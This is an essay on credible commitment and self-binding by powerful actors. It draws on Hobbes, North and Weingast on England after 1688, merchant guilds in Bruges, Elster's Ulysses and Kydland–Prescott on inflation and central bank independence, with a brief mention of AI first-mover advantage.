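# Why Dominant Actors Sometimes Bind Themselves

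## What a credible commitment is and why it is hard for the powerful

A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to believe will be kept. Economists, political scientists and lawyers use the term mostly about governments, which promise to repay loans or to leave private property alone. Private parties can make a promise credible by signing a contract that the state will enforce. A ruler, a governing party or a legislature has no state above it to enforce its promises, and the more complete its power, the less reason others seem to have to believe it. Yet powerful actors sometimes accept limits that they cannot easily remove, and scholars have long tried to explain why.

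The problem of whether others can rely on a powerful actor's promises now also arises with artificial intelligence. A first mover, meaning the state or company that first obtains AI far more capable than anyone else's, might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position.

### The power to release oneself

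Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of Civil Laws* he argues that the sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, is not subject to the laws of the state. The sovereign makes and repeals laws, so he can repeal any law that troubles him, and someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already. Hobbes reasons that no one can owe an obligation to himself, "because he that can bind, can release". He also thinks it would not help to set a judge over the sovereign. A judge who could punish the sovereign would be the new sovereign, and would need someone to punish him in turn, and so on without end.

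Hobbes's conclusion, though, is limited to the man who is "bound to himself only". Later in the same book he warns kings against giving up a power in the hope of taking it back when they please, because foreign states will support whoever holds them to the promise. One of his examples is Thomas Becket. William the Conqueror had sworn not to infringe the liberty of the Church, and the Pope later backed Becket, an archbishop, against Henry II. Hobbes thought this a reason for kings to promise less, but it also shows that people outside a king's reach could hold him to his word.

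The legal version of the puzzle is sharper. J. L. Mackie, in *Evil and Omnipotence*, asked whether the British Parliament could make a law that forbade any future parliament to socialise banking and also forbade the repeal of that same law. If it could, later parliaments would no longer be sovereign. If it could not, there would be an intelligible law that today's Parliament cannot make, so it would not be sovereign now. Mackie resolved this by separating laws about everyone else's conduct from laws about the legislature itself. A parliament with unlimited power over both kinds of law can take power away from its successors. No one can consistently hold both that today's parliament has unlimited power to make rules for legislatures and that every later parliament will still have unlimited power to make ordinary law.

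The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called sovereignty "self-embracing" if it can limit itself and "continuing" if it cannot. Either is logically possible, and a country's courts and officials settle which one it has. *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (Law, 2005) reports that British courts have treated Parliament's sovereignty as continuing, though they may let Parliament impose stricter procedures on itself. *Abdicating and limiting Parliament's sovereignty* (Goldsworthy, 2010) explains that, on the continuing view, Parliament can repeal, expressly or by implication, any statute that purports to limit it.

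A special procedure may do little to bind an ordinary majority that wants to get round it, as a recent British case shows. Under the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, an early election in the United Kingdom generally required the votes of two thirds of the House of Commons. In 2017 the Commons backed an early election by 522 votes to 13, according to the House of Commons Library. In 2019 Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked for one three times and fell short each time. He then turned to a new bill that set an election for 12 December, according to an LSE blog post. The bill needed only a simple majority, though the Institute for Government points out that it also had to pass the House of Lords and was open to amendment. The two-thirds rule delayed Johnson by some weeks but could not stop a majority determined to hold an election.

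### What makes a promise believable

It is hard to make a promise credible because the promiser may later be tempted to renege, which means breaking the promise after the other side has done its part. The temptation is greatest then because the promiser already has what he wanted. Economists call the more general problem time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best today is no longer the one the planner will want to carry out later. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* illustrates it with kidnapping. A government does best if kidnappers believe that it never pays ransom, but once they hold a hostage, it has a strong reason to pay.

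One answer is self-binding, or precommitment, which means acting now to remove, delay or penalise an option one could otherwise take later. *Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) gives an example of each main method. Hernán Cortés sank his boats to remove the option of withdrawing from Mexico, both for himself and for his men. A man who wants to lose weight can still eat, but he penalises overeating by authorising his boss to cut his wage by 5 per cent for every extra kilo he gains in a month.

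A promise may also be believable because the promiser will still want to keep it. In *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, the economic historian Douglass North uses the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's distinction between two kinds of credibility. A commitment has motivational credibility if the parties still want to honour it when the time comes. It has imperative credibility if they cannot do otherwise, because someone coerces them or they have lost the discretion to choose. Sánchez-Cuenca objects that the motivational kind is not a commitment, since people who want to follow a plan anyway have no need to bind themselves. This is right about self-binding, but it matters less to a lender, who wants to be repaid and cares little whether the borrower acts from self-interest or compulsion.

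The motivational kind is also hard to do without. Coercing a ruler takes judges, soldiers or taxpayers who are willing to act, so it depends on their motives. This is why North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, insist that a constitution has to be self-enforcing. A rule is self-enforcing when each party with the power to break it has an interest in keeping it. Such a rule avoids Hobbes's endless series of judges because it needs no final enforcer above everyone else.

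An actor can look bound without being bound. Law distinguishes effective commitments, which work only if they actually constrain, from persuasive ones, which work as soon as others believe in them. A dieter needs an effective commitment, while a borrower needs only a persuasive one and may prefer to fool the lender. Law's example is the sinking fund that Robert Walpole introduced in eighteenth-century Britain. On Law's account, the fund was meant to convince the public that the state would repay the national debt, not to repay it. Politicians tended to raid the fund for other uses. Evidence that people trusted a limit is therefore weaker than evidence that it held when someone powerful wanted to cross it.

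### A loan to a ruler

North and Weingast use a loan to a sovereign to show what reputation can and cannot do. The ruler promises to return the principal with interest on a set date, and no court can make him pay. He may still pay because he will want to borrow again. In many simple models of repeated dealings, that motive is enough to make him repay.

Some numbers make the logic visible. Suppose the ruler has borrowed 100 and now owes 110. If he defaults he keeps the 110, but nobody ever lends to him again. Access to future loans is worth 15 a year to him, starting next year. Let *d* be the weight he puts on next year relative to this one, so that a coin next year counts as *d* coins today, a coin the year after as *d*², and so on. Access to future loans is then worth

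15*d* + 15*d*² + 15*d*³ + … = 15 × *d*/(1 − *d*).

Repaying makes sense only if this sum is at least 110, which requires *d* to be at least 0.88. A ruler with a *d* of 0.9 values his future credit at 135 and pays. If a war then endangers his throne, he cares much less about years he may not live to see, and his *d* falls to 0.7. His future credit is now worth 15 × 0.7/0.3, or 35, so he defaults, even though the debt and the yearly value of the credit are the same as before.

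Early modern European states were often at war, and North and Weingast point to a long history of reneging under the fiscal strain of major wars. North adds that a ruler's mortality also shortens his horizon unless he cares about his heirs. A ruler can also default in peacetime. If a second group of lenders appears, credit from the first group might be worth only 5 a year. Even at a *d* of 0.9, the ruler then values that credit at 45, and he can default on the first group. North and Weingast cite two medieval cases that fit this pattern. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France seized the wealth of the Templars in similar circumstances.

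Lenders can make the same calculation, so the ruler's freedom to default costs him money even in years when he has no intention of defaulting. If lenders fear a war before the due date, they may lend only as much as a ruler at war would repay, which is a debt of 35 in this example. Or they may charge for the risk. If they put the chance of a war and a default at one in ten, they need a promise of about 122 to collect 110 on average. But a debt of 122 is more tempting to repudiate, and the *d* at which repaying makes sense rises to about 0.89.

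An outside penalty changes the result. Suppose an assembly also responds to a default by withholding taxes worth 75 to the ruler. At a *d* of 0.7, he would lose 35 in future credit and 75 in taxes, which together equal the 110 he would gain. North and Weingast argue that institutions add to reputation in this way where reputation alone falls short. They may underrate reputation a little. They write that rulers have very seldom committed themselves through good behaviour alone, yet they also cite research by John Veitch which found that medieval states generally honoured their debts, with major repudiations as the exceptions.

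When no outside penalty is available, the parties can sometimes rely more on reputation by dividing a bargain into small steps. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first risks being cheated. If they alternate small contributions instead, neither ever risks more than one small sum. The method works only if there is a next instalment, and it does not protect against a single breach large enough to end the dealings for good.

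### Three questions to ask of any limit

A dominant actor that entrenches a rule may be exercising power rather than limiting it. Sánchez-Cuenca compares two rules that a government might write into a constitution, one that closes shops on Sundays and one that forbids the government to subsidise public enterprises. Both are hard to repeal, so the government has tied itself to both. But the Sunday rule restricts shopkeepers and passes the government's own preference on to its successors. Only the subsidy ban prevents the government from doing something it might want to do.

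The credibility of a commitment depends partly on who can enforce it. Schelling observes that companies benefit from the "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. Enforcers must also be able to see a breach. They cannot measure compliance with a promise to stimulate exports "as much as possible", so the parties may have to settle on a cruder target that everyone can observe. But enforcers do not always need the power to compel payment. The United States Congress created the Court of Claims to hear money claims against the federal government, although no court can compel Congress to appropriate the money. A Supreme Court plurality opinion noted in 1962 that Congress had refused to pay only fifteen times in seventy years. Law argues that such a court makes the government's promises more credible even though it cannot collect. One plausible reason is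 that a public judgment settles what the government owes, so a refusal to pay can no longer be presented as a dispute over the debt.

The strength of a commitment depends partly on who can release the bound party. Schelling's house buyer wants to convince a seller that he will pay no more than $16,000, so he makes a bet with a third person that costs him $5,000 if he goes higher. The seller can undo this by offering the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. In public life, the usual way out is the amendment path, the procedure for changing a rule, including whose consent the change needs. An actor whose consent is necessary is a veto player. Some limits end without anyone's consent because they contain a sunset trigger, a date or event at which a power or rule lapses unless someone renews it. The default outcome is what happens if the parties fail to agree on anything new. An actor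 that likes the default outcome can get its way by refusing every proposal.

According to Sánchez-Cuenca, the obstacles that make a commitment hard to undo also tend to make it hard to adopt, so commitments that are easy to make are usually easy to break. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law meant to balance the federal budget by 1991, with automatic cuts if it missed its targets. Congress exempted some crucial programmes and rewrote the schedule of cuts in 1987, and the deficit in the target year was $265 billion. Even a constitution gives no absolute guarantee. Article 79 of the German Basic Law bars amendments to certain provisions, but on Sánchez-Cuenca's reading a legislature could amend Article 79 itself, and any constitution fails if enough people stop treating it as binding.

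### Four explanations

An actor strong enough to break its promises might still accept limits for three reasons. First, limits can bring in resources, because people lend to and invest with a ruler who cannot simply take their money. North and Weingast interpret the English settlement after 1688 this way. Second, actors may distrust their own later choices and restrict them in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Third, those in power may accept limits as insurance, because they could one day be at the mercy of their successors.

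In the fourth explanation, a leader accepts limits to win the support of allies or keep potential rebels quiet. The economist Roger Myerson explains why a promise alone may not satisfy the allies. A leader competing for power needs many active supporters, who expect a reward if he wins. Once he has defeated his rivals, he may no longer need these supporters to enjoy power, and he may be tempted to ignore what he owes them. This is the power shift problem, in which a promise loses force once others can no longer punish the leader for breaking it. Supporters who foresee this have reason to ask, while he still needs them, for a hold on him that will survive his victory.

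## The view that limits increase a ruler's power: North and Weingast on 1688

A ruler who can take whatever he likes may end up with less than one whose power is limited. People hide wealth they expect him to seize, and they are unwilling to lend to him if he repays only when it suits him. A ruler who accepts limits may therefore gain more in money and cooperation than he gives up in freedom.

Jean Bodin, a French jurist, came close to this view in his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576), although the book is best known as a defence of absolute monarchy. Like Hobbes after him, Bodin held that a sovereign cannot bind himself by his own laws. But he gave kings much advice about what to leave alone. He wanted the king to grant honours and pardons himself and leave punishment to magistrates, so that those punished would blame the magistrates. He also warned that a prince's word loses its force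 once people think he keeps it only under oath or for payment.

Stephen Holmes (1995), in *Passions and Constraint*, argues that limited government can be more powerful than unlimited government, and he treats Bodin as an early source of the idea. Richard St. John, in a review of the same title, explains that Holmes's Bodin tells the king not to try to save souls or punish heretics, for the strategic rather than moral reason that the attempt would only provoke rebellion. The king should also keep the old representative assemblies for strategic reasons, as "indispensable tools of royal government".

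In *More Liberal Than Thou* (The Mises Review, 1998), David Gordon objected that Bodin thought some limits were matters of logic, such as a king's inability to abolish the monarchy, however much he might gain by it. Gordon also asked what the limited monarch was meant to be more efficient at, since limited and unlimited states attempt different things. North and Weingast offer an answer for seventeenth-century England, where both limited and unlimited kings wanted money, above all for war, and the limited ones got far more of it.

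### A Crown that could not borrow

When the Stuarts came to the English throne in 1603, people expected a king to "live on his own", which meant paying for government out of his estates and customary dues. Parliament granted taxes mainly for extraordinary needs such as wars. The king's own income fell short. In 1617 the Crown took in £450,000 and spent £486,000. It covered such gaps by selling land, which reduced its income in every later year. Elizabeth I had already sold a quarter of the Crown lands after the war with Spain, James I sold another quarter, and Charles I sold the rest.

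The Crown also demanded loans under threat. North and Weingast list four of these forced loans:

| Year | Amount | Interest rate | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1604–05 | £111,891 | 10% | About £20,000 still unpaid in December 1609 |
| 1611–12 | £116,381 | 10% | £112,000 still unpaid in July 1616 |
| 1617 | £96,466 | 10%, cut to 8% in 1624 | Unpaid until 1628 |
| 1625 | £60,000 | 8% | Unpaid until 1628 |

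In 1617 James I took out a one-year loan. When it came due, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. He then paid no interest for several years, while the lenders "agreed" to a new renewal each year. When the Crown demanded another loan in 1626, it sent leading refusers to prison or held them ready for service abroad. By the 1630s it could not borrow at all, either in London or from foreigners. The Stuarts had reneged even though the hope of future loans gave them a strong reason to repay.

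The Stuart kings broke other promises too. James offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The Crown also sold monopolies over established trades, such as soap and starch, to people who had not built them up. In 1640 it seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety, and many of the merchants went bankrupt.

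England already had laws against some of this. Common law judges ruled against the Crown's monopolies in 1601, and Parliament banned most of them in 1624. But the king could issue proclamations without Parliament, and he could take disputes to the Star Chamber, a royal court that could reverse judgments against him. He also paid the judges and could dismiss them. James I dismissed Chief Justice Coke, and Charles I dismissed Chief Justice Crew, for ruling against the Crown. As long as a king could find money elsewhere, he could ignore these limits.

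The opposition won the civil war that began in 1642, but its remedies did not last. Parliament had abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and after the war it abolished the monarchy, then restored it in 1660. The later Stuarts borrowed more successfully than the earlier ones until 1672, when Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of short-term debt in the Stop of the Exchequer. The Crown gave its creditors long-term loans in place of their notes, and much of the interest was still unpaid in 1688. North and Weingast note that the size of the suspended debt shows the late Stuarts could raise substantial sums before the Stop. This is a little awkward for their thesis, since Charles II faced few limits, but they maintain that nothing before 1688 suggests the dramatic change that followed.

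The Crown then turned on its political opponents, the Whigs, by issuing new charters to the boroughs that elected members of Parliament. In the mid-1680s the rechartered boroughs returned 104 members, only one of them a Whig. With the Whigs out of the way, James II began to attack his own supporters, who joined the opposition and removed him in the Glorious Revolution of 1688.

### Why the settlement could enforce itself

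Parliament offered the throne to William of Orange and his wife Mary, and changed the terms on which monarchs held it. Only Parliament could now raise new taxes, and it limited the income the Crown could collect without parliamentary approval. It soon gained the right to audit government spending. The Crown could no longer call or dismiss Parliament purely at its own discretion. Royal prerogative became subject to the common law, and judges came to serve during good behaviour, which meant that only a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses could remove them.

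Parliament thereby gained a veto over taxes and the terms of loans. The king could still change a loan's terms in an emergency, but only with the consent of Parliament, whose members represented the lenders. This protected lenders better than a king's oath, and it left more room to respond to a crisis than a flat ban on changing the terms.

North and Weingast give two reasons why the arrangement was self-enforcing. The first is the threat of removal. Parliament's side had dethroned Charles I and James II within forty years, so a new king had to take the possibility seriously. The settlement and the Declaration of Rights also set out what would provoke removal, which helped opponents coordinate, because people who want to resist a king need to agree on when he has gone too far.

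The other reason is that Parliament, in exchange for a greater say, agreed to provide enough tax revenue to put the government on a sound financial footing. The Stuarts had broken their word mainly because they were short of funds, and Parliament had made the shortage worse by withholding grants. Regular taxes removed much of the motive for reneging, whereas the threat of being deposed only made reneging riskier. On North and Weingast's account, the bargain suited William so well that he and Parliament set a series of precedents that strengthened it.

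North and Weingast also explain why Parliament did not take the king's place as predator, though they considered its motives "no more lofty than those of the Crown". Anyone who wanted a private favour at public expense now needed the Crown to propose the spending, the Commons to grant it and the Lords to agree, and might still have to face the courts. Parliament had also destroyed the machinery that the early Stuarts had used to enforce their regulations, and many interests would have opposed rebuilding it. The Whigs who came to dominate Parliament drew their support from merchants who wanted the government to leave their business alone. Judges were also now hard for anyone to dismiss.

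These reasons explain why property was safe better than they explain why people in general were safe. Parliament represented wealth holders, and people it did not represent had no veto. North and Weingast note that the balance between Crown and Parliament lasted "well over sixty years", but that the Crown's power, which was the main check on Parliament, declined in the later eighteenth century. Law concludes that the settlement moved the problem of unlimited power from the Crown to Parliament.

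### What the Crown could raise afterwards

William went to war with France almost at once, and the government changed the way it borrowed. It began to assign a new tax by statute to each long-term loan, so that the king could not decide each year whether to pay the interest. In 1698 it added a general fund to cover any shortfall in these taxes.

The Bank of England, founded in 1694, made it harder for the Crown to default on its lenders. The government needed another large loan and invited the subscribers to incorporate as a bank that would manage its loan accounts. The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. Because the Crown's loans went through the Bank, a default on an old loan would also endanger the money from a new one. A ruler could no longer easily cheat one group of lenders and turn to another, as Edward I and Philip IV had done. The founders had feared that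 subscriptions would come in slowly, but investors took up a third of the loan on the first day and another third over the next two days.

Before the Revolution, the government owed about £1 million, or 2 to 3 per cent of national income, and spent about £1.8 million a year. In 1697, nine years after it, the government owed £16.7 million, around 40 per cent of national income, and spent £7.9 million. By 1720 the debt had reached £54 million. The government did not use inflation to shrink these debts. Prices rose by a little over 20 per cent between 1690 and 1710 and then fell back.

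The cost of borrowing fell over the same decades. The government paid 14 per cent interest on its long-term loan of January 1693, between 6 and 8 per cent on loans in the late 1690s, 5 per cent on a loan in 1721, and 3 per cent on loans in the 1730s. A tax that raises £140,000 a year covers the interest on a debt of £1 million at 14 per cent, and on almost £4.7 million at 3 per cent.

A borrower who wants much more money would normally have to offer a higher interest rate. The English government borrowed many times more and ended up paying a lower rate, from which North and Weingast infer that lenders thought the risk had fallen. They acknowledge that economic conditions contributed but argue that these cannot explain how suddenly the debt grew. Historians have since disputed how much of the change came from the settlement and how much from heavier taxes.

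The dates and rates of government loans fit a slow growth of trust better than an immediate effect of the settlement. In March 1694, five years after the settlement, the government still paid 14 per cent on one loan, though it paid only 8 per cent on the Bank of England's, whose subscribers also received a valuable charter. Holland had been borrowing long-term at 4 per cent before the Revolution, and the first English loan at that rate in North and Weingast's list dates from 1728. They argue that lenders came to expect repayment as they gained experience of the new institutions.

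North and Weingast also look for signs that private property had become safer. Trade in one class of securities rose from about £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million a year in the early 1710s. Interest rates on private credit roughly followed those on public debt. This evidence is weaker because they have almost no figures for private credit before 1688.

The gain in power was nevertheless large. North and Weingast judge that England could not have beaten France without its new ability to borrow. France began the period as the leading power in Europe, and its king faced fewer formal limits. By 1765 France had lost Canada and was close to bankruptcy.

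### Who bound whom

North and Weingast write that the reforms were "forced, often violently, upon the Crown", so the benefits don't show that a king chose to limit himself to gain them. The reforms followed a century of conflict that included a civil war and a revolution, in which Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The Stuarts had fought the limits, even though these later brought monarchs more money than coercion had ever brought the Stuarts. In a summary, Law calls the result "accidental genius".

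North and Weingast also think that the Crown nearly won. Unlike the kings of France and Spain, Charles I had no standing army to put down the first uprising. They argue that if there had been one, the Crown would have controlled it, and England might have developed more like those countries. Their financial argument therefore depends on the king's military weakness, which let Parliament bargain over taxes because he could not send soldiers to collect them.

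A standing army frees a ruler from his subjects only if its officers and men obey him. James II had such an army in 1688, but it did not save him, because some of its senior officers deserted to William, who had landed with troops of his own.

James II did not bind himself, but William III comes closer to having done so. He took the throne on Parliament's terms and mostly kept to them, and in return he wanted a war against France. The government's spending in 1697 was more than four times its level before the Revolution, and the Crown's old revenues could not have covered it. William also gave up less than it seems, because his predecessors had used the powers he surrendered and he had not. The settlement still left him with far more power than a figurehead.

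William's predecessors had turned down much the same bargain. Parliament repeatedly offered James I and Charles I revenue if they would respect property and stop creating monopolies, but the kings often dissolved Parliament without an agreement. If accepting limits was so profitable, their refusals need explaining. The kings may have been short-sighted, or they may have thought they had a better option. In the 1630s new customs duties nearly made Charles I solvent without Parliament, and absolute monarchy was gaining ground on the continent. If talks failed, Charles would go on ruling alone, whereas William had a war to pay for and needed an agreement.

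In *Lineages of the Rule of Law* (2003), Holmes turns this into a general condition, which he takes from Machiavelli. Governments make their behaviour predictable when they have goals, such as fighting off an invasion, that require the willing cooperation of soldiers and taxpayers. They stay unpredictable when they expect to gain more that way. Holmes points out that this implies the rule of law will grow or shrink as rulers' goals and calculations change. Limits that a ruler accepts to get resources are therefore most secure while he still needs those resources from people who can refuse him.

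### Merchants who could punish a city

Medieval trade may offer a case in which rulers gained by letting others punish them, without a revolution forcing them to do so. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, ask how the ruler of a trading city could convince foreign merchants that he would not rob them or let others rob them. Their answer is the merchant guild, which had power over its own members. Greif restates the argument in a later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

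A merchant who has been robbed can refuse to come back, but in a busy city his absence hardly matters. For example, a ruler might value a yearly payment at nine times its amount and collect 500 a year in taxes from a hundred merchants, each carrying goods worth 30. He will not rob them all at once, because he would gain 3,000 in goods and lose taxes worth 4,500 to him. But if one merchant leaves, the others take over most of his business, and the ruler loses only 1 a year, which is worth 9 to him. Since he gains 30 by robbing that merchant, he profits from robbing one, and then another.

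If all hundred would leave after a single robbery, the ruler would lose 4,500 for the sake of 30, and everyone would be safe. But such a boycott tends to break down. Once the city is empty, the first merchant to return might bring the ruler 9 a year, which is worth 81. The merchant knows this gives the ruler good reason to treat him well, so he is tempted to return. The threat of a boycott is believable only if the merchants can punish those among them who break it. A ruler who wants more trade therefore gains if foreign merchants have an organisation that is strong enough to hurt him and that he does not control. Greif and colleagues think this explains why powerful rulers helped foreigners to set up guilds, which would be odd if guilds were only cartels.

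The German merchants in Bruges are Greif's main example. They obtained trading privileges there in 1252 and had a local office, the Kontor, which could not punish merchants back in their home towns. After repeated abuses, they joined most of the other foreign merchants in moving their trade to Aardenburg in 1280. Bruges negotiated and the merchants returned two years later, but the city then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards and kept mistreating the Germans. In 1284 the German towns showed that they could discipline one another by shutting Bremen's merchants out of every Kontor for refusing to join an embargo on Norway. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges on their own, and this time the city kept its word. Trade in Flanders grew for the next fifty years.

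During another embargo in 1358, Bruges tried to split the Germans by offering special privileges to Cologne, one of the towns taking part. Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360. Like an English king after 1688, Bruges profited from a limit that it would have escaped during a dispute if it could.

*Social Capital and Collusion* (Dessí and Ogilvie 2003) rejects this account of why guilds existed. Most merchant guilds were local bodies that held monopolies from their own rulers and did little foreign trade. Guilds often caused insecurity by fighting rivals over privileges. Most large trading centres had at least half a dozen foreign guilds, so a ruler who cheated one could usually go on trading with the others. When Pisa's merchants boycotted Sicily in 1137, for example, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. Dessí and Ogilvie think rulers supported guilds because guilds paid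 them. Rulers granted monopolies in return for fixed payments and loans, which they didn't have to share with tax collectors. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) describes guilds as a way for businessmen and political elites to enrich themselves at everyone else's expense.

Dessí and Ogilvie's objection is strong against the claim that guilds arose to make rulers trustworthy, since most guilds had no foreign ruler to deal with, but it is weaker against the claim that an existing guild could discipline a ruler. They point out that smugglers weakened the embargo of 1358 but accept that even a partial boycott by a large guild could have some effect, and Bruges did settle.

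## The view that rulers bind themselves against their own future choices: Elster's Ulysses

The merchants in Bruges and the Parliament in London restrained rulers who would have escaped those limits if they could. A ruler might also want a limit for his own protection, because he expects to choose badly later. Seneca writes that Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, found letters that men of doubtful loyalty had sent to his rival Pompey. Caesar burned them unread, though nobody could have made him do it, because he wanted to avoid any chance of being angered by them.

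The best-known example of self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*. The Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, and Ulysses wants to hear it and live. On the advice of the goddess Circe, he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster built a theory of self-binding on this scene in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and revised it in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000).

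### Reasons and devices

Elster's Ulysses is not fully rational, since a fully rational man would listen to the Sirens and sail on. But he knows his weakness and guards against it. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) sets out the conditions Elster placed on self-binding in 1979. The person must deliberately act now to make a later decision more likely, so a smoker who forgets his cigarettes at home has not bound himself. He must also change something in the outside world, because a mere resolution to be strong relies on the willpower he lacks.

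In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of the later book, Elster separates the reasons for self-binding from the devices used to achieve it. One reason is passion, such as the anger Caesar feared. Another is a change of preference, as when a young man gives money away because he expects to grow less generous. The last is time inconsistency, which comes in two kinds. One arises when a person gives too much weight to the near future, and so always plans to start saving next year. The other arises from dealings with other people, as when a government vows never to pay a ransom.

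The devices work by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, or keeping the agent ignorant of it. The ropes took away Ulysses's option of swimming to the Sirens, and Caesar's fire kept him ignorant. A parliament that must vote twice, some months apart, has to delay its decision. A smoker who tells his friends that he is giving up can still smoke, Elster noted in 1979, but the penalty is their sarcastic comments. Elster thought this one of the most useful methods, because physical barriers usually demand too great a sacrifice.

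Passion can be a means of self-binding as well as a reason for it. For example, people bind themselves against their own anger, but they also commit themselves to anger to get their way, because others may give in to someone who is sure to fly into a rage.

The philosopher Bruno Verbeek distinguishes a Ulysses who loses his reason when he hears the song from one who keeps it but comes to want something else. If the song drives him mad, his earlier plan is clearly the better guide. If it only changes what he wants, the orthodox theory of rational choice implies that he should steer for the Sirens, because that is what he now wants most. Elster recommends self-binding in this second case too, though here an earlier Ulysses imposes his wishes on a later one who is just as sane. Political changes of mind, such as a government's reversal on tariffs, are often of this second kind.

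### The rope and the crew

Ulysses commanded the men who could untie him, so a rope alone would not have held him. He also had to tell them in advance to ignore any later order to release him.

Spinoza compared kings to Ulysses in a passage that Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He called the fundamental laws of a state the king's permanent decrees. Ministers who refuse a command that breaks these laws are therefore still obeying the king, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied up. Spinoza added that kings usually tell their judges to apply the law equally to everyone, including the king.

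This partly answers Hobbes, who held that a man bound only to himself can release himself at will. A king has to release himself through other people, who may prefer to follow his earlier order. But the answer works only if he cannot easily replace them. James I's dismissal of Chief Justice Coke is comparable to Ulysses replacing the sailors who refused to untie him.

### Inflation without a weak will

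Governments face temptations much like those of individuals. *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture*, the University of Oxford's announcement of a 2025 lecture by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, gives the examples of printing money before an election and imposing tariffs to please domestic lobbies. But Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed why a government might need to bind itself even if it faced no elections and never acted on impulse.

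One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people build there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees, which are expensive. The government may announce that it will never pay for any. But people can see that it will change its mind once the houses are there, so they build, and the government pays. A ban on building would have avoided the expense. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it freely, but inventors who expect the government to allow this will invent less.

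Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. Unions and employers agree on wages in advance, with some rate of inflation in mind. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour turns out cheaper than planned and firms hire more people. Kydland and Prescott write the relationship as

*u* = *u\** + λ(*xᵉ* − *x*).

Here *u* is unemployment, *x* is inflation and *xᵉ* is the inflation people expected. The natural rate, *u\**, is unemployment when people have guessed inflation correctly. λ measures how much unexpected inflation affects unemployment.

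Suppose that the natural rate is 5 per cent and λ is a half, so each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. Suppose also that the government and the public agree on how bad things are. They count 16 for each point of unemployment and add the square of the inflation rate. The total cost is then

16*u* + *x*² = 80 + 8*xᵉ* − 8*x* + *x*².

People have already formed their expectations when the government acts, so the government can change only the terms with *x* in them. The sum of these terms is lowest when inflation is 4 per cent, whatever people expected.

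| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 80 |
| 0% | 4% | 3% | 64 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | 96 |
| 4% | 0% | 7% | 112 |

If the government promises zero inflation and people believe it, it can reduce the loss from 80 to 64 by breaking the promise. People can work this out, so they expect 4 per cent inflation. The government then has to deliver 4 per cent, because stopping inflation would raise unemployment to 7 per cent. The country ends up with a loss of 96 instead of 80, and unemployment is no lower than if prices had been stable.

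Kydland and Prescott insist that short-sightedness is not the cause, since their policymaker considers the whole future at every step. But when he makes a choice, nothing makes him take account of how people's expectations of that choice shaped what they did earlier. Unlike Ulysses, he keeps the same judgment and goals throughout, and he is tempted only because other people have already acted.

### Officials whom the government cannot instruct

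The government could let an official who minds inflation more than the government does set interest rates. Suppose she counts 4 for each point of unemployment instead of 16. By the same calculation, she will choose inflation of 1 per cent. People will expect this, so unemployment will be 5 per cent, and the loss by the government's own measure will be 81 instead of 96.

This works only if the government cannot give the central banker orders. Once unions and employers have settled wages expecting 1 per cent inflation, the government would like 4 per cent, which would lower unemployment to 3.5 per cent and the cost to 72. If it could order her to allow that, everyone would foresee it and expect 4 per cent from the start. The cost would then be 96 again, whoever ran the central bank.

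Sánchez-Cuenca concludes from cases like this that delegation binds the principal only if the agent has different aims and real independence, since an agent under full control will do only what the principal would have done anyway. But an independent agent can also use her power against the principal. An official who cared nothing about unemployment would deliver zero inflation in this example, but she might also do nothing to soften a recession. Economists therefore recommend a central bank governor who is stricter on inflation than the government but not a fanatic.

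Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, shows how far such independence can go. On Sánchez-Cuenca's account, its measures brought down two coalition governments, in 1966 and 1982. In the first case, the bank's president, Karl Blessing, caused a recession that tripled unemployment, and Chancellor Ludwig Erhard fell from power. Blessing said he had needed "brute force to put things in order". Governments had given up real power over money, since they could not stop the bank when its policies hurt them.

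Cross-country research by Alex Cukierman and colleagues, which Sánchez-Cuenca cites, found lower inflation where central banks were more independent. How long governors stayed in office mattered more than the legal rules. This fits the story of the crew, because a law promising independence means little if the government keeps replacing the governor. The pattern does not prove that independence lowers inflation, since a public that hates inflation could explain both long-serving governors and stable prices.

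According to the political scientist Peter Hall, the unemployment this arrangement causes also depends on how wages are bargained. A central bank can often restrain wages by threats alone where a few large unions bargain for most workers, because the unions can foresee how it will respond. If thousands of firms and small unions bargain separately, none of them has much reason to hold back, and the bank may have to raise unemployment before they believe its threats.

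### Wax in the rowers' ears

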